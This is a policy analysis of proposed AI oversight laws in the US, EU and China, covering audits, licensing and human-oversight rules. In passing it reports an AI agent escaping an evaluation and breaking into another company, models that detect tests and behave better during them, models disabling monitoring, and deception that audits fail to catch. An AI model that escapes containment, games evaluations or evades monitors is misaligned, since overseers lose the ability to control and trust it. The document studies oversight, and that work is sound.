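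Without a statute, the administration can promise only leniency from its own agencies and cannot stop a state or private plaintiff from suing. Four days after the meeting, California sued OpenAI and cited the company's published findings against it.

Congress gave stronger protection in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies from liability when they share certain technical information about threats and defences. The Act would cover an attack method that an AI agent used, but it was not written for a company's account of how its own model escaped. It expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it.

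Aviation has a more suitable model. Pilots and others can report safety problems confidentially to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the information. If a pilot who broke a rule reports it within ten days, the FAA will usually waive the penalty, but not for deliberate violations, crimes or accidents. Federal law also bars the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in lawsuits for damages, although victims can still sue and prove the facts with other evidence.

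A similar law for AI could protect a developer's report without excusing the conduct it describes. It could waive regulatory fines for developers that reported promptly and completely, preserved the evidence and had not been reckless. OpenAI might have qualified for a waiver over the takeover of its package software on 5 July. It would have had a weaker claim over the break-in at Hugging Face, because it had restarted the evaluations after the takeover.

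The EU could offer something similar without new legislation. The code of practice already states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Herbosch suggests that the AI Office could treat developers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and focus on monitoring rather than sanctioning them. This would reward openness but leave the AI Office free to fine a developer that kept making the same mistake.

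## Independent audits and government evaluators

An incident report is still the developer's own account, and a regulator with no other evidence can prove a breach only if the developer admits to one. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to 300 hours of outside testing before a release, then reports 310. An attorney general could subpoena the time records, but would rarely have a reason to until something went wrong. An auditor would routinely ask for the records, compare them with the testers' invoices and perhaps repeat some of the tests. If the true figure was 90 hours, the state would then have documents and a witness from outside the company as evidence.

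Outsiders had much less access than this after the July break-in at Hugging Face. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only external investigation. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, working on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report.

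In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked Senate leaders to make audits mandatory and independent, because voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". Six companies have since promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors, but the companies can largely decide what those auditors examine.

### The two audits in the FRONTIER Act

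The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require two kinds of audit. One checks whether a developer follows its own framework, and the other checks whether its safeguards are good enough.

| | Compliance audit | Assessment of safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending in three years |
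| Auditor | Any competent third party without a financial interest in the developer | Independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department |
| Frequency | Every year | At least every six months |
| Officials who can see the full report | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Under Secretary and Attorney General |
| Public version | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Summary and redacted report within 30 days |

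The compliance audit would not catch a weak framework, so the largest developers would also need an assessment by an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that the government licenses to audit developers' safety practices. To get a licence, an IVO would have to submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it would keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary would have to find that the IVO was independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan was adequate.

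The developer would then choose and hire a licensed IVO. It would have to give the IVO unredacted records and access to its staff and systems, including those involved in internal deployment. The IVO would judge whether the developer's safeguards were adequate, which the bill defines as ensuring that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. There is no accepted way to make that calculation, so two honest IVOs could disagree about a model that speeds up vaccine research but might also help someone build a biological weapon.

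Each report would go to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the IVO would have another seven to give its opinion of the proposed fixes. By day 30 the developer would have to send the Under Secretary a response that included this opinion.

If the IVO concluded that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have to tell the Under Secretary within seven days. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment, for example after a critical safety incident. The bill's definition of such an incident is broader than California's because it includes any loss of control of a frontier model, even if nobody is hurt.

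A bad finding would have little direct effect unless the danger was imminent. If an IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend the model. For lesser problems, the developer would have to respond to the report, but the bill does not list failure to improve the safeguards as a punishable violation. The developer could face penalties of up to $1 million a day for refusing the IVO access, missing a required response or lying about its corrections. The Under Secretary might be able to close this gap through the licensing rules, which must cover when corrective action is mandatory.

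The revised bill still relies on IVOs. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would let the government block dangerous models but contains no binding federal safety standards. An IVO would presumably still have to decide for itself what counts as adequate.

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill with lighter rules. Under the draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judges the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

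### Government evaluators inside companies

Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models against government safety standards before internal or external deployment. A developer that failed to meet a standard would be breaking a federal rule, regardless of the commitments in its own framework.

Other industries already have inspectors on site. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, calls for examiners inside AI companies and points to the Pentagon staff who oversee production in weapons manufacturers' plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission likewise stations inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant in the United States.

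An on-site evaluator can ask questions before a decision takes effect. OpenAI restarted its evaluations on 7 July. An auditor who visited twice a year would probably have learned of this months later, but an on-site evaluator could have asked the day before what had changed. The evaluator would still have needed the power to delay the restart, or quick access to someone who had it.

Supporters of private auditors argue that government is too slow to develop the tests. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article about an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act, argues that researchers can learn a great deal by attacking a model but still cannot say when they have tested it enough to call it safe. It argues that the science has to develop fast, and that private verifiers might adapt their methods sooner than an agency would. Fathom, an organisation that promotes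 independent verification, likewise welcomed the FRONTIER Act as a way to build a competitive market.

The Institute for Security and Technology points out that a market for independent verification organisations (IVOs) would have to start from scratch. It suggests that government assessment could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers. Having so few customers is a serious problem for the market model, because IVOs would be competing for the favour of the same companies.

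Government evaluators have their own weaknesses. They would depend on Congress for money and on the Commerce Secretary for support, and the Commerce Department's secretive treatment of Anthropic in June suggests that its judgements might not always be purely technical. Inspectors can also grow too close to the people they work beside, which is why the Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits its resident inspectors to seven years at one plant.

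Congress could combine the two systems by giving a few government evaluators deep access and letting private auditors check their conclusions. The EU's AI Office can already demand documents and access to models, though it does not station staff inside companies.

### What an auditor needs to see

An auditor with access only to outputs can send a model questions and read its answers. This is enough to show that the model can write a working cyberattack or that it gives different advice to men and women. It cannot show that the model lacks a dangerous ability, because other questions might have revealed it. The auditor also cannot be sure that the answers come from the same model the company uses.

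Access to a model's internals lets an auditor examine the calculations behind an answer, including activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of the model produces as it processes text. Auditors can sometimes use activations to detect deception that is not apparent in the answer. Goyal and colleagues cite an experiment in which a team with access to a model's weights and training data discovered a hidden objective, while a team limited to its outputs did not. But an auditor cannot learn from a model's internals whether managers ignored a warning.

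An auditor trying to establish whether a developer followed its framework needs documents and interviews. The auditor may also need access to the model to test it, because documents and interviews do not reveal a dangerous ability that the company has never tested for.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

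1. AAL-1 is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mainly assesses particular systems.
2. AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the organisation.
3. AAL-3 would take still less on trust, but auditors do not yet have the technical or organisational means to carry it out.
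4. AAL-4, which is also not yet feasible, would let the auditor rule out significant deception by the company.

They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. So even if Congress required audits tomorrow, an auditor could not rule out deception by a determined company. Several contributors work for organisations that test models, including METR and Apollo Research, and might gain business from such a requirement, but their assessment of current audits is unfavourable.

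### Measuring the value of access

Goyal and colleagues tested how much auditors gain from deeper access, more data and more computing power. They simulated each auditor with a probe, a small neural network trained for one audit task. They varied how many of the target model's layers the probe could access, how many queries or transcripts it received and how many parameters it had. They ran each combination 64 times.

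In the first task, the probe estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small models with different gaps. Among the larger probes, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, where the gap can range from 0 to 1. Deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's outputs, so an auditor mostly needs more of them.

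The second task was to catch a cheating developer. The auditor asked about one input, and the developer sometimes returned the model's answer to a different one. Each probe's score was the probability that it would rate a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Across 1,500 small models, probes with access to only the final prediction scored about 0.5, however many queries or parameters they had. Full access raised the average by almost 0.2, to roughly 0.7.

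A developer could cheat in a similar way by sending an auditor's questions to a safer model than the one its customers or staff use. The experiment suggests that an auditor who sees only outputs might never notice.

The third task used four existing language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers had transcripts in which a model answered true-or-false questions, sometimes under instructions to lie. The probe had to tell the lies from the honest replies. On average, it scored as follows:

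| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Hidden layers are the layers between a model's input and its output. With one visible, 100 transcripts were more useful than 3,000 with none visible. Nearly all the benefit came from the layer closest to the output, and each additional layer added 0.01 or less. For this kind of audit, a developer could therefore keep most of its model's internals private with little loss of accuracy.

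How well the probes worked depended heavily on the kind of lie. With full access and the most data, they averaged 0.99 on the kind they had trained on but only 0.67 on others. In one of the new settings, where a model under pressure chose a different answer from the one it gave in neutral conditions, probes for two of the models did no better than guessing, scoring 0.49 and 0.47. More data usually made the probes slightly worse on unfamiliar lies, probably because they had become too specialised.

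These figures do not predict how well anyone could audit GPT-5.6, because the models in the first two tasks were tiny and the researchers knew the right answers in advance, which a real auditor would not. Better probes might also achieve more with the same access. But the experiments give legislators a reason to specify auditors' access according to the purpose of the audit, because auditing for discrimination requires different access from auditing for deception.

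### Who pays the auditor

In 2000, Enron paid Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved its books, $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding large debts. An auditor that depends on its client for money has a reason to overlook problems, even without a bribe.

The July FRONTIER text deals with this only in part. For compliance audits, it forbids payments that depend on the results and bars the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other. For IVOs, it requires the Under Secretary to write rules on conflicts of interest and sources of funding. An IVO could lose its licence if a model it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had failed to make the recommended corrections. This would discourage lenient reports, but might also encourage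 IVOs to list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves.

The bill would weaken another incentive by shielding IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed. Victims could sue only for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The shield might attract auditors who could not afford to insure themselves against a billion-dollar disaster, but it would also remove much of the financial risk of doing the work badly.

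Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that stop developers from seeking out a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people moving between developers and audit firms. They also want a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one Congress created for accountants after Enron.

A stronger remedy is to stop developers from choosing their auditors. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this with pollution audits in Gujarat, India. They assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The Commerce Department could run a similar scheme for AI, since the FRONTIER Act already lets it collect registration fees from large developers. Random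 assignment would be harder with only two or three qualified auditors.

### Too few auditors

That shortage could delay the whole scheme. Developers would have to hire an IVO within a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one able to take a client. If no applicant qualified for a license, this duty would never begin. If the department took its full 180 days to write the licensing rules and then approved an IVO immediately, the duty would begin about 18 months after enactment, and the first report could arrive six months later.

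Five developers with two reports a year each would need only ten audits a year, which is manageable. The difficulty is finding people who understand frontier models and do not work for, or hope to work for, the companies that build them. Developers can outbid both audit firms and the government for such people. To spread the work, the July text lets IVOs subcontract to specialists while remaining responsible for the result. It also requires a yearly report to Congress on the state of the market.

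### Trade secrets and public reports

Developers have good reasons to limit what auditors can take away. A stolen set of weights could give a rival or a hostile government the model itself, and even ordinary queries can help an outsider copy its abilities. Every auditor with deep access is another possible target for thieves.

Auditors can do much of their work on the developer's premises, so the model's weights need not leave. The July text lets a developer require on-site review and restrict copying and note-taking during compliance audits. A developer may impose only reasonable security rules on IVOs, "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and the IVO must describe any significant limit on its access in its report. Brundage and colleagues note that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and security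 testers under strict terms.

The July text would limit what the public sees by allowing redactions to protect a developer's trade secrets, cybersecurity and "risk-prevention mechanisms", among other things. Since an assessment of safeguards is largely about risk-prevention mechanisms, a developer could try to remove most of the useful detail. Federal officials and participating state attorneys general could challenge a redaction, and the Under Secretary would have 30 days to review it. Customers, journalists and independent researchers could not challenge redactions or obtain the reports through a freedom of information request.

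The Under Secretary would receive an unredacted copy of the compliance audit report, but the bill gives the Attorney General, who would have to take the developer to court, a right to see only the redacted copy. The Justice Department could presumably get the full report from the Under Secretary or through a lawsuit, but the drafters could make that unnecessary by giving the Attorney General a right to the unredacted copy too.

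### Models that behave differently when tested

From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected laboratory emissions tests and turned on the full pollution controls only during them. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road. An AI model may also detect a test and behave better during it, even if nobody at the company planned this. An auditor could then report in good faith that an unsafe model was safe.

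More realistic tests help, but a capable model may still notice small signs that a situation is artificial. The model's activations might reveal that it is behaving deceptively, although the poor results on unfamiliar lies suggest that auditors should not rely on a single detector. Auditors can also examine ordinary use, as the Volkswagen researchers did. If a model never disables monitoring in an audit but tamper-resistant logs show it doing so in its work inside the company, the audit has missed that behavior.

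This kind of comparison requires access that continues after the formal test ends. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) argues more generally that short tests and internal demonstrations reveal little about how AI systems perform in practice, and that the law should require continuing evaluation. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings should expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. A developer that gave a model new tools or weaker safeguards could not keep citing a favourable report on the older version.

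## Government approval before a model is released

A critical audit does not keep a model off the market unless the law lets someone block the release. Release approval, also called licensing, bars a developer from releasing a model until an authority permits it. OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, as CSIS notes, and a bill in the previous U.S. Congress would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models. Congress passed no such law, and the informal reviews that the White House began in 2026 have no statutory basis. China, however, has required approval for most public chatbots since 2023.

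### Who has to prove what

Release approval keeps a model off the market until its developer shows that it is safe enough, instead of letting the developer sell it until an authority shows that it is dangerous.

American drug law shows why it matters whether a company can start selling a product before officials have reached a decision. Under a 1938 statute, a manufacturer had to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe, but could start selling it after 60 days if the agency had not objected. In 1960 and 1961 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept the sedative thalidomide off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period. Thalidomide turned out to cause severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval, and manufacturers have since had to wait for the FDA to explicitly approve a new drug before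 selling it.

Suppose a developer has trained Heron, an imaginary model, and wants to release it. The developer sends the regulator a notice listing the computing power used, the results of its own tests, the safeguards and the intended customers. The regulator has 60 days to decide whether to approve the release.

Evaluators then test the exact version that the developer plans to release. Heron completes 14 of 20 simulated attacks on company networks with its safeguards off. When the safeguards are on, an outside team still gets Heron to help in 9 of 60 attempts. Tests on biological weapons are inconclusive. Volunteers using Heron plan a laboratory procedure slightly better than those using a search engine, but each group has only 30 people, so the difference could be due to chance.

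The regulator approves Heron with conditions. The developer must fix the bypasses and withstand a second round of attacks before launch, and only vetted security firms may use the full hacking abilities. Heron may not answer detailed questions about dangerous pathogens until the developer runs a larger study. The approval covers only this version, so the developer must apply again before adding powerful new tools or weakening a safeguard.

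The condition on pathogens follows from who bears the burden of proof, because nobody knows whether Heron makes biological weapons easier to build. While the evidence is inconclusive, the answers stay blocked if the developer has to show safety, but stay available if the regulator has to show danger.

The developer appeals, arguing that a rival already sells a model with the same abilities. A US court would normally check whether the authority had followed the law, considered the evidence and explained its decision, but would not repeat the tests. The conditions would usually stay in place during the appeal. If the law had not required approval before release, Heron would have stayed on sale while the authority gathered evidence and went to court. If the developer had published the weights, the authority could not have got them back even if it had won.

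The standard of proof matters as much as who bears the burden. Suppose the evidence indicates a 30% chance of a serious safeguard failure. If the standard is "more likely than not", the developer would win whoever bears the burden, because the safeguards have a 70% chance of holding. Under that standard, moving the burden would change the result only where the evidence was missing or evenly balanced. To stop Heron at 30%, the law would need to move the burden to the developer and set a stricter standard, such as 95% confidence that the safeguards will hold.

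### Five American designs

Federal drafters have answered these questions differently. A dash in the table means that the comparison by Hashim and colleagues gives no deadline.

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | Revised FRONTIER Act | AI Risk Evaluation Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Release of an advanced model | Internal or external deployment | Evidence of danger | Training with more than 10^26 operations | Evidence of danger |
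| Decision-maker | New Commerce Department regulator | Commerce Secretary | Commerce Department | Energy Department runs tests but approves nothing | Federal court |
| What someone must show | Developer must obtain approval | Model must meet government standards | Government must justify a block (July text) | Developer must cooperate with testing | Government must prove an imminent catastrophic risk |
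| Deadline for a decision | – | – | None; release needs no decision | None; testing starts within 90 days of enactment | None; release needs no decision |
| Internal deployment | Approval applies to release | Covered | Audits cover it (July text) | Testing duty applies, release ban does not | Rules on containment failures and automated research |
| Appeal | Federal court by default | Federal court by default | Expedited hearing, then federal court (July text) | Developer can contest fines in court | Higher federal court |

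Only the MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on 3 December 2026 according to Targeted News Service, would be a full licensing law. Independent verification organisations would assess the models. Hashim and colleagues regard the bill as in effect a formal version of the Trump administration's current practice. The bill could still give developers more protection than they have now. General administrative law lets a company challenge a final agency decision in court unless Congress has provided otherwise, but the export statute that the government used against Anthropic in June mostly removes that right.

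The SAFE AI Act would make it illegal to deploy a model that fails a government standard, and would also let the Commerce Secretary block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. In the announcement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy, the bill's Republican sponsor, said developers should be able to "show they've done their homework" before wide use. In practice, this would be close to licensing, though much would depend on standards that nobody has written yet.

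The FRONTIER Act leaves the first decision on release to the developer. In July, Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that companies with a strong incentive to release a risky model would weigh its costs and benefits themselves. The government could halt the model only after that decision. At the developer's hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order to halt it, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The July text would also have made such orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so the Commerce Department could not have used an export letter for that purpose.

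Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, a developer above the threshold would have to give the Energy Department its code, training data, weights and other technical details on request. A developer that deployed the model without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day, and publishing the weights would count as deployment.

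Unlike a licensing system, the U.S. Senate bill sets no standard that a model must meet before release. A developer that complied with the testing programme could release its model even after an alarming report, because the ban covers only developers that fail to comply. Within 360 days of enactment, the Energy Department would have to submit a plan recommending standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements based on the test results. If tests suggested that superintelligence was likely to arise, the department would also have to draw up options for oversight, which could include nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

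Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the senators were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill in September 2026. The same day, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators expected none of the pending AI bills to move.

Within five months, Anthropic proposed a strong version of this control and then a weak one. On 10 June it published a framework for testing like the Federal Aviation Administration's, under which the government could block or reverse deployments that failed, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. Two days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users. The bill that Anthropic circulated in October would instead require the government to seek a blocking order in court. Hashim explains that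 the Commerce Department would have to make its own detailed case, whatever an independent evaluator had found, and that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. The judge would also have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public.

Nathan Calvin of Encode complained that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. This omission matters less than it seems, because the judge would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking the model. But the draft's instruction to the judge would give a developer another argument after the government had proved its case. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds, and it would never let the Commerce Department set standards for a safe model.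 Calvin therefore expects the draft to make blocking a model harder than it is now. After the leak, Anthropic promised to revise the preemption language.

Hashim attributes the draft to a company that a capricious executive branch had targeted, which seems plausible given the order of events. The draft would protect Anthropic from another sudden ban imposed without evidence, but it would protect every other developer too. Heron, which has a 30% chance of a safeguard failure, would almost certainly go on sale under Anthropic's draft and probably under FRONTIER too.

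### China's filing system

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023, cover services for the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, as most chatbots could, the provider must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China. This filing works as an approval because officials test the service themselves and can hold up the filing, though the official term means "filing" rather than "licensing". The administration had published 346 completed filings by the end of March 2025 and has kept adding to the list.

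The review mostly concerns a model's output. A technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks, including incitement to subvert state power, discrimination and breaches of trade secrets. The provider has to write at least 2,000 test questions. The model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a random sample of at least 1,000 of them. It must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The provider also has to check samples of its training data.

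Chinese officials can set such exact pass marks because they know which answers they want to prevent, and anyone can read an answer and score it. The same method would reveal little about whether Heron could hack into a bank. The Chinese system also illustrates why American critics worry about licensing: officials who can hold back a chatbot over its hacking skills can also do so over its political answers.

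The measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A Chinese company can therefore run a powerful model internally without filing.

### Delay, staff and small developers

Frontier models stay new for only a few months. The FDA's usual target for reviewing a new drug is ten months, by which time a developer might have replaced Heron twice. Delay can also make people less safe, because defenders could have used the new model to find and patch software flaws. A regulator can reduce this harm by letting security firms and hospitals use the model during the review, as Trump's June order encourages developers to do.

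A deadline limits delay, but the law has to specify what happens if the agency misses it. OpenAI's proposal of June 2026 included a mandatory evaluation by CAISI before release. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that CAISI could not have blocked the model, and the developer could have released it if CAISI missed the deadline. Under that rule, an understaffed agency would approve models by default, as the FDA did with drugs before 1962. If a missed deadline meant refusal instead, developers would be refused release because the agency lacked staff.

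The regulator would not need an enormous staff. At the recent pace of six new models in three months, there would be 24 reviews a year. If each review occupied one team for two months, the regulator would need four teams working without a break, and more to handle repeat applications. It would be harder to hire people that developers also want and to give them the right clearances. The government has classified intelligence and experts on weapons, but the Institute for Security and Technology notes that it lacks usable arrangements for applying them to model testing. Hawley and Blumenthal's choice of the Energy Department, which already runs some of the world's most powerful supercomputers, would solve part of the problem.

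Fees from developers could cover the remaining cost of reviewing models. Drug companies have paid for FDA reviews since 1992, and the agency has used the money to hire reviewers and decide faster. The fees now supply nearly half of its budget, which makes some critics doubt its independence.

Small developers also object that approval is harder for them to afford. The Institute for Security and Technology compares pre-release audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it tries to enter the frontier market. A large company can pay for lawyers and wait two months for revenue, while a start-up may run out of money. Exempting developers with low revenue would help, but it would leave the same gap as SB 53, because well-funded laboratories with few sales would also be exempt.

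The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has no revenue threshold, so its minimum fine of $1 million a day would apply to developers of any size. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue earns that much in less than an hour, though Biometric Update considers the fine high enough to hurt even the largest companies. A start-up would owe $30 million after a month. Free government testing would be a better way to help small developers than an exemption, because they would face the same safety standard without paying for the review.

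### No agreed test, and pressure on the regulator

A regulator that asks developers to prove safety must first decide what counts as proof. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. Even tests for hacking and for biological and chemical weapons lack agreed methods. Without such methods, a regulator could approve models based on impressions or refuse nearly all of them.

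Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, prefers the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers because Congress would not have to write technical standards into law. But a verifier has no better test for loss of control than the government. ARI argues that the government must have final authority to set and enforce the standards, whoever contributes to them.

Hawley and Blumenthal would have the government test models before writing standards, a reasonable response to the lack of evidence, but their timetable is short. If testing began on day 90, officials would have nine months of results for the plan due on day 360, perhaps from 18 models at the recent pace. A licensing law could also begin with the dangers that evaluators can measure best. It might set a pass mark for tests of attacks on simulated networks and handle less measurable dangers through conditions like Heron's limits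 on pathogen questions.

The best tests will probably come from developers, which creates a serious risk of capture, where a regulator comes to serve the interests of the companies it regulates. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a body that keeps updating its own standards is always open to influence from whoever knows the technology best. It recommends the ordinary procedure for binding rules, in which an agency publishes a draft, takes public comments and gives reasons for each change. This protects against capture but slows the agency down, which makes the problem of outdated standards worse.

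Politicians can capture a regulator too. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (November 2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's testing centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is supposed to be independent. Such contacts matter more when the centre's findings can keep a product off the market. A president could use the tests as a pretext to delay a model from a company that had criticised him.

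But a president can already do something similar with an export letter. A statute with written standards, public reasons and a right of appeal would make favouritism easier to detect, though it would also give a hostile official a permanent power to refuse approval.

### Licensing and the First Amendment

Developers could challenge a licensing law as a prior restraint, a rule that bars people from speaking until an official gives permission. US courts are more suspicious of such rules than of punishment after the speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state system for approving films. It held that a censor must decide quickly, go to court to stop a film, and bear the burden of proving that the film is not protected speech.

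If the same rule applied to AI models, the government could not require developers to prove a model is safe before releasing it. Congress would have to adopt something closer to Anthropic's draft, in which the government brings the case and bears the burden of proof.

The rule may not apply, because courts have disagreed about software. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish encryption code without an export licence. The court later withdrew that ruling so that it could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final judgment. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. It accepted that code is speech, but found that the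 order targeted what the program did.

Publishing a model's weights resembles publishing source code, although people cannot learn an idea by reading weights as they can by reading code. A company that charges people to use a model on its own servers looks more like a service provider, and it would probably have a weaker free-speech claim. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill covers both kinds of release.

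Congress could improve a law's chances of surviving a First Amendment challenge by basing decisions on what a model can do, not on the views it expresses. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court did not require *Freedman*'s full procedure for park permits, because officials granted them without regard to what people planned to say. It still required clear standards and access to the courts. A rule against releasing models that complete more than half of a set of network attacks might satisfy these requirements. A power to block any model that seems "unacceptably dangerous" would be harder to defend, unless the final text of the SAFE AI Act defined that phrase. A developer could also argue that a model's hacking ability consists of the text it writes, so any test of that ability is a test of content. The courts have not settled this question for frontier models.

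### Harm before release

Most of these laws would not have prevented the July 2026 break-in. OpenAI did not plan to release the prototype, so it would never have applied for approval. A strict licensing authority might have delayed the launch of GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI could still have used that model in the internal tests.

In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups told Senate leaders that companies had not been fully open about such incidents with unreleased models. The groups asked for more examination of models before internal and external deployment. Of the three current bills that Hashim and colleagues compare, only SAFE AI would clearly have the government test models before internal use. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, and require a specified level of human oversight, before any product is ready for release.

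Even this might not have covered the July incident, because OpenAI's agents escaped during an evaluation, and a company normally evaluates a model before deciding whether to deploy it internally. Unless the SAFE AI Act's final definition of deployment included evaluations, a developer could run the most dangerous tests before the duty began.

Release approval could increase the risk that a model escapes during testing. To find out how dangerous Heron is, evaluators have to switch off its safeguards and encourage it to attack computer networks, as OpenAI was doing in July. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require tests at least as aggressive as the attacks that officials expect. More tests of this kind would mean more chances for escape, whether the developer or the government runs them.

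Requiring approval for every internal test would be impractical, because a developer may produce new versions of a model every week. Congress could license the testing facility instead. American laboratories that handle anthrax and certain other dangerous pathogens must register with the government and accept inspections, even if they never sell anything. A similar rule for AI could require a developer to prove that its test environment was secure before switching off a model's safeguards there, and to get permission again if a model escaped. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have needed government permission to resume its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

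## Required human oversight and orders to shut a system down

Even a test with a permit can go wrong, and someone then needs to stop it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require that people supervise certain AI systems and be able to halt them. In the United States, the AI Kill Switch Act would let the government order a company to slow down or shut off a model.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes AI used in hiring, exam marking, credit scoring, border control and medical devices. The provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

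- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answers too readily
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, two such overseers must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can exempt the police and border authorities from this rule.

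Most of these duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, according to the law firm Cobalt. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. A system already on the market by the relevant date is generally exempt until someone significantly changes its design.

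Article 14 would not have applied to OpenAI's evaluations in July 2026 even without the delay. Hacking tests are not on the high-risk list, and the Act largely exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market. The separate rules for general-purpose models do not require a human overseer or a stop button.

### Do human overseers catch errors?

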